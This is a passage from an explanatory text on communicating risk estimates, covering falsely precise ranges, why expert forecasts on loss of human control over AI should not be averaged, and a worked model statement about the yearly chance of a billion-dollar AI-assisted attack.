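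A range can also be falsely precise, because experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. Analysts can reduce the problem by rounding their figures, saying which uncertainties a range includes, and showing how the result changes under a different model.

The objection to averaging is strongest for the loss of human control over AI, where experts' estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. An average would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It is more honest to publish the estimates of sceptics and concerned forecasters separately, with each group's reasons.

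### A model statement

A report on the running example could begin with these 77 words:

> There is about a 3% chance of at least one billion-dollar AI-assisted attack next year. If we knew the true attack rate, our estimate would fall between 0.07% and 13% (90% range). The main unknown is how often attempts succeed. These figures assume the inputs are independent; if the inputs rise and fall together, the chance is about 8%. Confidence is low because the inputs rest on expert judgement. One such attack would raise the following year's estimate to about 14%.

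The first sentence specifies the harm because readers disagree about what counts as a "major" attack, and the period because the chance over ten years is 19% instead of 3%. It gives the average chance, rounded because nobody knows the second digit.

Without the second sentence, a reader might mistake 0.07% and 13% for the risks in the best and worst years, instead of the limits of the analyst's knowledge about every year. A research funder can see from the third sentence where to look first, since the chance of success accounts for most of the uncertainty.

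The 8% figure comes from the same inputs, assuming they are fully dependent. It belongs in the statement because the 90% range covers ignorance about the inputs' values but not about how they are related. The sentence on confidence describes the evidence because the width of the range can't, since overconfident experts give narrow ranges. The statement leaves out whether the risk is acceptable because that depends on a limit the analyst doesn't set.

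The last sentence shows how much a single attack would change the estimate, which distinguishes this 3% from one based on a long record of attacks.
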